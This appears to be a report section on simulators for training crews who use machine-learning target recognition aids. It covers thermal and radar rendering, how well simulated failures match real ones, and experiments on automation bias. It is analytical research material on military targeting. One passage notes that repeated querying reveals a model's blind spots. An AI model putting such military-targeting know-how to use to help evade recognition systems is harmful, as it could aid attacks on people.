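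An error model built from logs contains only the errors its designers chose to include. *PEM* omits false alarms because it calculates errors only for objects that exist. Zhu and Feng leave them out as comparatively rare, yet in their real driving data the detector averaged 2.65 false alarms and 3.30 misses per frame. An aid built on such a model would never mark a rock as a tank, so trainees would have no reason to question its alerts. Combat logs would also lack some misses, because a miss is recorded only if somebody later finds out that a target was there. Vehicles that both the recognition model and the crew overlooked are the least likely to be recorded.

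## Tests of target recognition models on rendered sensor imagery

If a training simulator runs the weapon's own recognition model on rendered sensor imagery, the model can make errors that nobody scripted. These errors are useful for training only if the model would also make them in the field, which depends on how closely the rendered imagery matches the real sensor's output.

### From a warm vehicle to a thermal picture

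A thermal imager measures infrared radiation. For each point on a solid surface, the radiation that reaches the camera is roughly

signal = τ × [ε × B(T) + (1 − ε) × S] + A

where T is the temperature of the surface and B(T) the radiation that a perfect emitter would give off at that temperature. The emissivity ε is the share of B(T) that the real surface gives off. The surface also reflects part of the radiation S that arrives from the sky and surroundings. The air transmits a fraction τ of the total and adds a glow of its own, A.

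To render a tank in infrared, a simulator needs the temperature and emissivity of every panel. The temperature depends on the sun, the wind, the engine and how long the tank has been parked. Painted steel emits most of the radiation that a perfect emitter would, but bare metal mostly reflects its surroundings, so a warm bare panel can look cold under a clear sky.

Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, compared 20,000 synthetic infrared-style pictures of drones with 3,000 real ones. The researchers placed three-dimensional drones in front of backgrounds drawn by an image-generating model and gave each drone a glow of random strength. Real drones heat unevenly, and a measure of sharp brightness changes within the target was more than four times higher for real drones than for synthetic ones. The researchers also made the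 drones glow more strongly against dark backgrounds to keep them visible. This adjustment helps a model learn what a drone looks like, but it leaves out many of the low-contrast scenes in which real detectors miss drones.

The air between a sensor and a tank reduces the tank's contrast with the ground behind it, by half if the air transmits half the radiation. Fog effects in graphics software usually model visible light, which many kinds of haze and smoke block more than they block infrared. A simulator that uses the same fog for its visible and thermal views may therefore hide a tank that a real thermal imager would still show.

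The lens then blurs the picture. Blur mixes the radiation from a distant vehicle only a few pixels wide with radiation from the ground, so a renderer that calculates a single sharp value for each pixel will make the vehicle too distinct. The detector adds noise, which seems to be one of the easier steps to imitate. When Liiv and colleagues added random noise to some of their pictures, the overall texture came close to that of real pictures.

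The last major step is automatic gain control, the camera's adjustment of its own contrast. A camera may record about 16,000 brightness levels and compress them into 256 for the screen and the recognition model. Suppose the coldest and hottest objects in view are 1,000 raw levels apart, and the camera spreads that range evenly over the 256 (real cameras use more elaborate rules). A tank 30 raw levels warmer than the ground then differs from it by about eight display levels. If a fire stretches the range to 8,000 raw levels, the difference shrinks to about one. A simulator that omits this step will not reproduce the missed detection that the fire causes.

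The largest difference that Liiv and colleagues measured between their synthetic and real pictures was in how evenly the pictures used the available brightness levels. Gain control probably explains this difference, and it also makes real cameras differ from one another. On a measure of overall brightness, the synthetic pictures differed from the real test set by 29.9 units, while a second set of real pictures, from other recordings, differed from it by 18.8. A training simulator therefore has to imitate one particular camera, and the safest way is probably to run that camera's own processing software on the simulated signal.

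The researchers acknowledge that these pictures only resembled infrared. A simulator that calculates heat flow should represent temperature more accurately, so the researchers' measurements are a better guide to which steps can go wrong than to how good the best military renderers are.

### Radar pictures

Synthetic aperture radar sends hundreds or thousands of pulses from a moving antenna and combines the echoes into one image. A simulator traces the radar waves as they bounce off a three-dimensional model of a vehicle and calculates the strength and position of each echo.

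*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2026) compares two French simulators using the same vehicle models and materials. MOCEM searches the vehicle for shapes that give strong echoes, such as flat plates and corners, and applies a formula to each. Salsa traces many rays. To save time, both calculate the echoes from a single antenna position instead of simulating every pulse. This leaves out effects that build up as the antenna moves, such as gradual shadowing and some kinds of blur.

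Waves also bounce between the vehicle and the ground, so the same tank looks different on tarmac and on rough soil. A simulator that leaves out these bounces, or calculates them for a perfectly flat surface, changes the vehicle's appearance.

### Training on synthetic pictures and testing on real ones

Most of the recent military studies train a model on synthetic pictures and then measure how well it recognises real objects. Camus and colleagues tested their radar models on the real pictures in MSTAR, the collection that Shaya also used. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) later varied the simulated ground in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*. The thermal scores below are average precision for one of the detectors that Liiv and colleagues trained, and the radar scores are the percentage of vehicles identified correctly.

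| Sensor | Training pictures | Score on real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal | 20,000 synthetic | 0.463 |
| Thermal | 100 real | 0.698 |
| Thermal | 20,000 synthetic, then 100 real | 0.713 |
| Radar | MOCEM | 80.6% |
| Radar | Salsa | 86.4% |
| Radar | MOCEM and Salsa | 87.9% |
| Radar | Salsa, no bounces between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
| Radar | Salsa, flat ground | 79.4% |
| Radar | Salsa, best of nine rough grounds | 86.4% |

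In the thermal tests, the detector performed better after training on 100 real pictures than on 20,000 synthetic ones. The result depends partly on the score, which rewards accurately placed boxes. With a looser standard for the boxes, the detector scored 0.880 after synthetic training and 0.972 after real training, so synthetic training had enabled it to find most drones but not to outline them well. The gain from using both kinds of picture is small, and Liiv and colleagues did not repeat the training to see how much the scores vary by chance.

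The 99 per cent reached by networks trained on real MSTAR pictures can make the radar results look worse than they are. Shaya found that those networks can use clues from the ground. A model trained on simulated ground cannot, so part of the gap may reflect a weakness in the benchmark.

People are poor judges of whether such pictures are good enough. Camus and colleagues found it hard to tell simulated radar pictures from measured ones by eye, yet changing the simulator changed accuracy by almost six percentage points. In the later study, they also had Salsa cast its rays less densely, so that each covered ten square centimetres instead of one. The vehicles looked much the same, but accuracy fell from about 85 to 81.5 per cent.

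### Teaching a model and reproducing its failures

These studies test whether a model can learn from synthetic images. In an operator trainer, the model has normally already learned from real images, and it needs to fail on rendered scenes where it would fail on the real ones. Successful training on synthetic images is weak evidence that rendered scenes will reproduce those failures, because images can be useful for training without being realistic.

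Camus and colleagues randomly varied the noise, resolution and background of their training pictures so that the model would learn to ignore such differences. Operator training cannot use this technique, because the trainee needs to see what the model does in one particular scene. Liiv and colleagues added nearly 20,000 colour photographs of birds to the synthetic drone pictures. This made the training set less like the real thermal pictures, but the detector's score on those pictures rose from 0.463 to 0.522, perhaps because it learned from the birds to tell similar shapes apart.

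A renderer might be too crude to train a model from scratch but still good enough to trigger a known failure, such as missing a tank that is as warm as the ground.

In their later study, Camus and colleagues built synthetic counterparts of all 3,203 MSTAR test pictures, which made it possible to compare failures picture by picture. Their best models, trained on nine kinds of simulated ground, got about 13 per cent of the real pictures wrong and on average 6.4 per cent of the synthetic ones. They do not report which pictures the models got wrong in both sets, but because there were fewer than half as many synthetic errors as real ones, on average at least half of the real errors had no counterpart in simulation.

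The researchers had altered the synthetic test pictures to make them harder, which complicates the comparison. The models might have done even better on unaltered ones. The result fits the concern that a model trained on a simulator's pictures will perform better in that simulator than outdoors. Any simulator used to train operators of such a model would make it look more reliable than it is.

### Measuring failure agreement

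Failure agreement is the overlap between a model's failures in simulation and in reality. To measure it, a tester runs the same model on real scenes and on a rendering of each one, and records whether the model was right each time.

Suppose the model is tested on 1,000 pairs of real and rendered scenes, and makes 100 errors on the real scenes and 100 on the rendered ones. Its accuracy is 90 per cent on each, however many of the errors fall on the same pairs.

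| | Overlap no better than chance | High overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong on the real scene only | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong on the rendered scene only | 90 | 20 |
| Right on both | 810 | 880 |
| Same outcome on both | 82% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.78 |

If the two sets of errors had nothing to do with each other, a tenth of the 100 real errors would also be errors in simulation, which gives the ten in the first column. The outcomes would still match in 82 per cent of pairs, because the model is usually right on both. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

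kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The first column therefore gives (0.82 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0, and the second gives (0.96 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

A trainee in the first simulator would see the model fail in 100 scenes, 90 of which the real model handles correctly, and succeed in 90 scenes where the real model fails. The simulator would reproduce the model's accuracy exactly, but the trainee would learn nothing useful about which conditions call for extra care. With high overlap, 80 of the 100 simulated failures would occur in scenes where the real model also fails.

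Kappa doesn't show which of the two kinds of disagreement is more common. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses "false confidence" for a real failure that the simulator doesn't expose and "false alarm" for a simulated failure that doesn't occur in reality. Suppose a model fails on 100 real scenes but on only 40 of their rendered versions and no other rendered scenes. Kappa is about 0.55, and it would be the same for a second simulator with the real and rendered results swapped. The first simulator misses 60 real failures, which could teach gunners to trust the aid when they shouldn't. The second shows 60 failures that don't occur in reality, which could teach them to waste time on checks or to ignore a good aid. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend publishing all four counts.

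Right-or-wrong counts also leave out the kind of error. If the model misses a tank in reality but labels it a truck in simulation, both outcomes count as wrong, but the trainee has a label to check only in the simulation.

### Paired tests in driving and robotics

The most relevant paired test comes from automated driving. Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Zero Domain Gap*, recorded twenty 20-second stretches of motorway traffic in California with three lidars. They rebuilt each stretch in simulation, with the same vehicles in the same places, and ran one already trained driving system on both the real and the simulated lidar data.

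Average precision differed by only 0.047 between real and simulated data. But when the researchers treated the system's detections on real data as the reference, it repeated only about 80 per cent of them on simulated data. Measured against that reference, the simulated detections had an average precision of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical output. In one variation, the researchers used the real recordings to correct two faults in the simulated signal. This agreement score rose from 0.77 to 0.83, but the original difference in average precision also grew slightly, from 0.047 to 0.056, so a developer who looked only at that difference would have thought the correction made the simulator worse.

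Agreement fell most, from 0.77 to 0.49, when the simulator left out the movement of other vehicles during a scan. A lidar takes about a tenth of a second to sweep round, so a moving car appears stretched or squashed. The researchers say most lidar simulators used in driving research leave out this movement.

These figures measure agreement on all detections, including easy ones, so agreement on errors alone could be lower. The corrections from real recordings show what a better simulator might achieve, but a trainer could not make them for an invented battlefield, where no such recordings exist.

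Robot tests show that similar success rates in simulation and reality are weak evidence that a model behaves the same way in both. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), a learned model controlled a robot arm in paired simulated and real attempts. On one task it failed 24 of 52 attempts in simulation and 23 of 52 in reality, but the pairs could have shared as many as 23 failures or none. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between simulated and real success rates for a robot model trained only on real demonstrations, and treats this as evidence that the simulator is adequate. The correlation is based on only eight tasks, so its 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.07 to 0.95. On one of those tasks, the robot usually succeeded in both settings but "in different ways".

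A simulator can overstate or understate how well a system performs, so its results cannot be assumed to err on the safe side. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tested disturbances that might make a neural network steer a robot out of bounds. Simulation caught about 67 per cent of the disturbances that caused failures on the physical robot and missed the other 28. The simulator in *SO-101 Bench* mostly understated performance, with lower success rates than reality in 13 of 15 combinations of task and object type. In one combination, the arm succeeded in 1 of 21 simulated attempts and 11 of 21 real ones.

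Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a small self-driving car with a detailed simulated copy. They found important differences in behaviour and in which failures appeared, but under some conditions the simulated results carried over to the real car. Under some others, the model's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict what would happen on the track. A weapon trainer might likewise be usable under some conditions, with a list of those in which its failures have matched real ones.

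Newer rendering methods start from recordings of real places. *DecoupleGS* (2026) uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded scene as many small, soft-edged blobs that software can draw from new viewpoints. A driving planner's predicted paths were off by 0.76 metres on average with real pictures, 0.82 with these renderings and between 0.94 and 1.15 with three other simulators. The small difference between real pictures and these renderings is encouraging, but these are again averages, and the planner could be making its errors in different places. The method may also suit thermal pictures less well. A reconstruction from thermal recordings made one evening would contain that evening's temperatures, and showing the scene at noon would require the heat calculations that the recording was supposed to replace.

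Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Of these, 132 compared simulation directly with reality. Only 61 measured more than one of the four things the reviewers say matter for a test: the sensor signal, the driving system's behaviour, the vehicle's movement and the safety outcome. Only one of the 235 measured whether people behaved the same way in a simulator as in a real vehicle. The reviewers call for new collections of paired runs that report the full table of passes and failures.

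### Running the fielded model in a trainer

Even a renderer with good failure agreement must be fast enough for live training. To simulate a thermal imager that delivers 30 frames a second, the simulator has 33 milliseconds to render each frame, imitate the camera's processing and run the recognition model. The *DecoupleGS* renderer produces 45 frames a second, or one every 22 milliseconds. If the same processor did all the work, that would leave 11 milliseconds for the camera processing and the recognition model. The simulator can calculate surface temperatures in advance because they change slowly, but it has to recalculate blur and gain whenever the gunner moves the sight.

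The ray experiment with Salsa suggests that reducing detail, as developers may do to keep video running smoothly, can affect the recognition model before anyone notices a difference on the screen. Simulators don't need to render radar pictures as quickly, because operators usually study stills rather than video. With rays of one square centimetre, Salsa produces a picture of a single vehicle in about 0.02 seconds.

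Test results can also depend on the weapon's processor. Developers often store a model's numerical settings less precisely to make it run faster, which can change a label when the model scores two labels almost equally. Moving a model to another processor can also be difficult. Liiv and colleagues tested three kinds of detector but could not convert one to the faster, less precise format for their speed tests. Driving researchers avoid the problem by connecting real vehicle hardware to simulated inputs. An embedded trainer that runs the vehicle's own model already uses the right processor.

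Secrecy is a harder constraint, because anyone who can show a model enough scenes can find out what it misses. Each copy in a training centre gives more people the chance to learn how to hide from it. An army could keep the model in a sealed unit that takes in pictures and returns only labels, but a patient user could still search for its blind spots. The army could also limit the most revealing exercises to a few secure sites, though most operators would then practise on something else.

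### Virtual targets in a live picture

A trainer can insert virtual targets into a live sensor feed instead of rendering the whole battlefield. The crew looks at real ground through the real thermal imager, and the software adds a tank to the picture before it reaches the recognition model. The background, the haze and most of the camera's peculiarities are therefore real.

Driving researchers use similar mixtures. In 26 of the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, the system under test received a combination of real and simulated content. *LiDARsim* (2020), an earlier paper from Manivasagam's group, describes a simulator that builds its scenery and vehicles from real lidar recordings, and cites previous work that added computer-drawn vehicles to real camera pictures.

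The inserted vehicle, which the recognition model has to identify, is still a rendering. When Manivasagam and colleagues replaced vehicles reconstructed from real scans with models drawn by artists, agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.68 with the same background. An army will often have only drawn models of enemy vehicles.

A virtual tank also has to affect its surroundings. In a real thermal picture, a hot engine can change the contrast of the whole scene through the camera's gain control. If the software adds the tank after that step, the rest of the picture will not change. A vehicle pasted into a radar picture would lack the signal bounces between vehicle and ground, and leaving these out lowered Camus and colleagues' result by about 8.5 percentage points compared with their best simulated ground. The software also needs the distance to every tree and wall, or the tank will appear in front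 of cover that should hide it.

Such errors could make the model's task too easy. A recognition model might react to an unnaturally sharp edge around the inserted tank, much as the infrared detectors reacted to stray characters of printed text. Trainees would then see the aid find nearly every virtual target and might expect it to find real ones as reliably. To check for this, a tester could park a real tank on the range, record it, and insert a virtual copy in the same spot after the tank has left.

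### A fair test for a weapon trainer

A fair test would use the version of the model that crews have in the field, on the same kind of processor. The tester would record real vehicles of known identity on real ground, including many scenes where the model fails, such as vehicles under nets, in haze or at the same temperature as the ground. Neither the model's developers nor the people who tuned the renderer would have used these recordings before the test.

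A separate team would build the rendered copies from measurements of the site, the weather and the vehicles, without seeing the model's results on the real pictures. Otherwise the team might adjust a scene until the model made the same error on it. Camus and colleagues took a similar precaution after comparing the two radar simulators, repeating the work on a second collection that the team producing the synthetic pictures had never seen. They report similar results.

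The tester would then publish the four counts for each condition and each kind of error, along with the model's confidence scores, because a single overall figure could hide the difference between good agreement in haze and none under nets. The test should also include a second real recording of each scene, made a few minutes later. The model's results will differ between the two real recordings, and a renderer can't reasonably be expected to match a real recording more closely than another real recording does. If kappa between the two real recordings is 0.8, a renderer that reaches 0.78 is about as good as it can be.

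When testers estimate how often real failures recur in simulation, the number of failures matters more than the number of scenes. If 80 of 100 failures recur, the true rate probably lies within about eight percentage points of 80 per cent. If 16 of 20 recur, the margin is about 18 points. A tester who wants separate results for haze, nets and heat therefore needs enough failures in each condition.

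Such a test would still cover only fixed recordings. A gunner who doubts a label can turn the sight, switch cameras or drive closer, and the model's output in the simulator should then change as it would in reality. Manivasagam and colleagues did not test this, because their simulated vehicle followed the recorded route. A weapon tester could record several approaches to the same tank and check whether the model's error disappears at about the same distance in the simulator as in the recordings. The tester should also hold back all scenes from some conditions, such as fog, until the renderer is finished, because a trainer will mostly show scenes that have no real counterpart.

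None of the studies described here tests a weapon trainer this way. Armies or contractors may have run such a test without publishing it, since the results would reveal the weapon's blind spots, and this report may have missed a published one. Researchers could at least attempt a small version with SAMPLE, a public dataset that Camus and colleagues describe. It contains pairs of measured and simulated radar images of ten vehicle types, with 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing. They could train a model on the measured training images, then run it on both the measured and the simulated test images.

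The result would probably make the simulator look better than it is, because SAMPLE's simulated vehicles match the real ones in unusual detail and its pictures cover only a limited range of viewing angles. There may also be too few errors to compare. A model that was 99 per cent accurate, as the best are on MSTAR, would get only about five of the 539 measured pictures wrong.

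## Experiments that expose trainees to machine failures

Even a simulator that reproduced a recognition model's real errors would be useful only if seeing those errors changed how trainees treated the machine afterwards. Psychologists have tested for this effect with simpler machines. They typically train one group with an aid that fails and another with one that works, then make the aid fail for both groups.

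Several of these experiments come from the Berlin Institute of Technology and use AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Its subsystems keep oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits until a valve or sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, gives a diagnosis and proposes a repair. Participants can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading stays hidden until they click on it and disappears after ten seconds. The software logs every click, so the researchers know what participants looked at. Participants must also divide their attention between this work and two side tasks.

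Like a targeting aid, it can cause its user to make errors of commission by indicating the wrong fault, or errors of omission by giving no warning of a fault.

### Practice with wrong diagnoses and with missed alarms

The Berlin group first tested the effect of showing trainees wrong diagnoses in an experiment with 24 participants. Some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the researchers told a control group only that the aid might fail. In the later test, participants who had seen the wrong diagnoses cross-checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the control group did. While the aid showed no alarm, however, they checked the system no more than the control group did.

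That last result came from an exploratory analysis, so the group designed a second experiment around missed alarms. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed instructions. The students learned to find and manage faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it.

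During training, the aid caught all ten faults for one group and missed two of the ten for the other. The students recorded each fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback after every 20 minutes of training, so they would learn of any fault the aid had missed. The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth and handled the rest correctly.

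Bahner and colleagues measured complacency towards the alarm by how many readings a student opened per minute in the two minutes before a fault. They recorded an omission error if the student had not responded before a reading left its permitted range.

| Result in the test | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
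| Students who overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Students who overlooked the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The groups were small, with 8 of 10 students (80 per cent) in one and 2 of 11 (18.2 per cent) in the other, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It had almost vanished by the second missed alarm, probably because the first had taught the warned group what the others had learned in training, but a tank crew that learned this way would have to overlook a real tank first.

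Practice with missed alarms had no measurable effect on how students handled diagnoses. On average, they checked 60 per cent of the relevant readings before ordering a repair. At the end, 74 per cent followed the wrong diagnosis, and the proportion was almost the same in both groups. With only 23 students, though, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference of 30 percentage points. Students' own habits mattered more. Those who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89 per cent of the relevant readings during earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it.

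### Why the lesson stays specific

Wrong diagnoses and missed faults require different kinds of checking. An alarm signals when to check a diagnosis and which readings to look at. The operator has no such cue when the aid misses a fault, and can catch it only by continuing to sample readings while attending to other tasks. Someone who has learned that diagnoses can be wrong has a reason to check them, but no particular reason to keep looking for missed faults.

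Bahner and colleagues regard this as a sign of good judgement, since the students distrusted only the function that had failed. They acknowledge that in an earlier experiment by Muir and Moray, distrust did spread from one function of a system to another. Whether distrust spreads may therefore depend on the machine, or on how clearly its users can tell the functions apart.

If the same holds for a targeting aid, a gunner whose training includes no failures except wrong labels will examine the small images on the touchscreen more carefully but search the ground no harder than before. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function, which for a targeting aid means at least missed targets, false alarms and wrong labels.

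These experiments did not test whether the lesson is even narrower, applying only to the causes of failure that trainees practised. A gunner who has practised with a system that misses tanks in haze might not search harder when the tanks are under nets. If each cause of failure needs its own practice, no course will cover them all. Patriot crews' continued trouble with situations outside their training suggests that this danger is real.

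### One early failure

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested 88 engineering students on the same simulation to see how long such a lesson lasts once the machine works properly again. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier conference paper on the experiment, reports that the students practised for about four hours and had to pass a test of manual fault-finding before they could take part. The researchers told all the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check it.

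They then divided the students into four groups of 22. For two groups, the aid's first diagnosis in the experiment was wrong. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. The other two groups had the same runs without the early failure. No group worked for more than four half-hour blocks, but the researchers told everyone to expect five so that nobody could guess when the experiment would end.

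| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The combined difference is barely statistically significant. One more error among the students with an earlier failure would have raised the p-value above the usual 5 per cent threshold. Nearly all of the difference comes from the shorter runs. After 20 correct diagnoses, 3 students without an early failure made the error, compared with 2 students with one. These numbers are too small to show that the protection faded, but they are also poor evidence that it lasted.

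The amount of checking the students did is better evidence for a lasting effect. In the longer runs, students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, while the others opened 92.0 per cent. The gap did not close over the two hours, and the extra checking did not measurably slow the first group.

Trust, rated on a ten-point scale, followed a different pattern. It fell sharply after the early failure and recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but never reached the level of the group whose aid had not failed. The final failure lowered it again, but by less than the first. Manzey and colleagues explain this with two feedback loops. In one, each correct diagnosis raises trust a little and makes checking seem less necessary, and skipping a check has no bad consequences as long as the aid is right. In the other, a failure has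 the opposite effect, and a much stronger one.

The students' checking did not return to its earlier level when their trust did, so an instructor who asks trainees how much they trust an aid may learn little about what they will do with it. Slides published by the National Academies in 2021 also say that the correlation between trust and actual dependence on a machine is often low.

### Looking without seeing

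Checking the aid's diagnosis did not always prevent errors. In another experiment in the same paper, Manzey and colleagues gave students one of three versions of the aid, and 18 followed a wrong diagnosis. Eleven of them had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading once the numbers stopped fitting the diagnosis, while those who followed the aid did not slow down.

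In the experiment with early failures, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the aid's wrong advice, 6 had not checked everything. Another 4 had checked everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. Only one student knew the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not say clearly why.

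A training system that only logs whether a gunner looked at the daylight view before firing would pass someone who looked but took nothing in. Instructors could use the researchers' method of freezing the exercise just after a decision and asking the gunner what was in the picture.

Students also checked less when checking took more effort. With all three versions of the aid, they checked almost everything when the fault was simple, but less when it was complex and they had to operate the controls and watch the effect. The drop was most noticeable with the most automated version, which carried out the whole repair once the student agreed. Gunners may likewise skip a check that means turning the sight away from the target, particularly if they can accept the aid's proposal with one touch.

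### A vanished aid and a wrong one

Switching the aid off is easier than staging a wrong output, but one experiment on a simulated environmental control system suggests that it is a poor substitute. Participants completed several trials with a perfect aid, which then either became unavailable or gave a wrong answer. Both failures made people slower and less accurate and increased their workload, but the wrong answer reduced accuracy much more. People given a wrong answer may not realize that they still have to find the fault themselves, which is obvious when the aid is gone.

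In a further experiment, 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable, prone to wrong diagnoses, or prone to missing faults. A week later, they took a three-hour test in which the aid failed in both ways. Those who had trained with missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, which fits the Berlin group's finding that practice with misses doesn't help with wrong advice. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did. Training also left the groups with different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the test.

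A trainer that can stage only a few failures should probably prioritize wrong labels over a dead screen. That ranking may not hold for missed targets, because a missed tank can stay hidden until it fires, whereas a missed fault in a life-support system eventually shows up in the readings.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects beginners and experts, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. It also concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

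The experiments support the review's conclusion that training cannot prevent these errors, if "prevent" means "eliminate". Of the students who had practised with missed alarms, 2 of 11 still overlooked the first one in the test, and 2 of the 44 who had met an early wrong diagnosis still followed another. The conclusion is too strong if it means that training makes no difference, because errors fell from 80 to 18 per cent in the first case and from 20 to 5 per cent in the second. Dietrich Manzey co-wrote the review and all the papers on the Berlin experiments, so this is not a dispute between rival groups. The 2012 paper suggests that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

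The review's claim about instructions is better supported. Every student in the missed-alarm experiment had been told that the aid could fail, and 8 of the 10 who had only been told this overlooked the first missed alarm. A student who hears a vague warning and then watches the aid succeed ten times out of ten probably gives more weight to the successes. Seeing the aid fail changes that experience, and it also shows the student what a failure looks like on the screen and what its consequences are.

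None of the Berlin experiments had a group without any warning, so they show what experience adds to a warning, not whether warnings alone help. The warnings were also too general to tell trainees where to look for errors, unlike a warning that the aid misses tanks that are as warm as the ground. The need for such specific knowledge is why Hawley's team wanted Patriot crews to learn the causes of the system's errors. A recent experiment on autopilot failures gives this idea some support. Trainees who explored the autopilot with guidance diagnosed later failures correctly more often than the other groups, and chose a suitable working mode faster than an untrained control group.

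People learn from experiencing a failure only if they find out about it. In AutoCAMS, the students could see that a diagnosis was wrong because the alarm light stayed red after the repair. The experimenter's feedback told them about missed alarms. A gunner who destroys a wreck that the aid labelled as a tank may never learn of the mistake, and would then count the engagement as another success for the machine. In a simulator, the instructor can point out such mistakes afterwards.

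### How many failures to inject

The Berlin experiments got results with very few failures, using two missed alarms among ten faults in 2008 and one wrong diagnosis in 2012. None of them compared different numbers of failures, so there is no evidence on whether trainees would learn more from five than from one, or at what point they would start to reject good advice.

A trainer could simply let failures occur as often as they do in reality. If a share p of the aid's labels is wrong and errors occur independently, the chance that a trainee sees no wrong label among n labels is

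chance of none = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of labels that are wrong | 50 labels in training | 100 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 8% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 90% | 61% |

Training at a realistic error rate teaches less about an aid's failures when the aid is more accurate. If an aid gets one label in 100 wrong, more than a third of trainees would finish a course of 100 labels without seeing an error. They would be in the same position as the students whose aid had always worked, and perhaps more confident because they had trained. Real errors also come in clusters, which makes an error-free course even more likely.

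Raising the failure rate in training may lead gunners to check too much. Missing two faults in ten was reasonable in an experiment, but a gunner who sees one label in five go wrong may expect the same in combat. Suppose each check takes five seconds. A gunner who checks every label spends 25 seconds for each error found if one label in five is wrong, but 500 seconds if only one in 100 is wrong. Against a drone that arrives in 17 seconds, needless checks could be fatal. The gunner may also stop using the aid, which the National Academies slides list as the opposite mistake to complacency.

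One way round this is to increase the number of difficult scenes and leave the aid's error rate within each kind of scene alone. In the earlier example, the aid missed 2.5 per cent of targets in good contrast and 40 per cent in poor contrast, or 10 per cent overall. A trainer in which half the encounters have poor contrast would raise that to

0.5 × 2.5% + 0.5 × 40% = 21.25%

Trainees would see twice as many misses, but what they learned about each condition would still be accurate. They would be misled only about how common poor contrast is, which they can judge for themselves by looking through the sight. The method works only if the developers have measured the error rate for each condition and the gunner can recognise the condition. It would not work for a model's failure on a particular mud pattern, because the developers would not have measured that error rate and the gunner could not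 recognise the pattern.

Failures with no visible cause need a different approach. An instructor could stage several in one session, tell trainees that the session is unrealistic, and follow it with longer exercises in which failures are rare and unannounced. The 2012 experiment gives some reason to stage the first failure early, before trainees get used to skipping checks after a run of successes. It does not show how soon crews need a refresher, because its longest run lasted two hours and a crew may use a reliable aid for months.

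### Students, short sessions and soldiers

Manzey and colleagues think engineering students are fairly similar to the people who operate industrial plants. The researchers are more worried that they had to compress into hours effects that normally develop over months or years. Longer service could weaken the memory of a failure in training, but it also brings real failures, which could renew that memory.

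Experience may not protect operators either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. If the same is true of gunners, results from beginners could understate the problem among veteran crews, who may also be harder to retrain.

The error rates are a poor guide to any other setting, including a tank, because they varied widely even within one laboratory. Among students with no earlier practice in catching wrong diagnoses, about 20 per cent followed one in the 2012 experiment on early failures and 74 per cent did so in the missed-alarm experiment. Both experiments used versions of the same simulation and students from the same kind of course.

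In AutoCAMS, the readings always clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis, so a student who checked properly could be sure of finding the error. Gunners often lack that certainty. A gunner looking at a warm wreck through haze may check everything available and still not know whether the machine is wrong. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether people will check than of whether checking will help them. The participants also worked alone, under no threat and with more time than a tank crew would have.

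All of these experiments tested trainees in the simulator they had trained in. They therefore could not have detected whether trainees stay alert in the simulator, where they know instructors plant errors, but relax in the vehicle, where nobody does.

The aids in the Berlin experiments failed at scripted points, and none used machine learning. Van Paassen (2024) reasonably expects that operators will still need simulator training with automation failures when AI enters the workplace, but does not test this. There appear to be no public results from any army exposing soldiers to failures of a machine-learning targeting aid.

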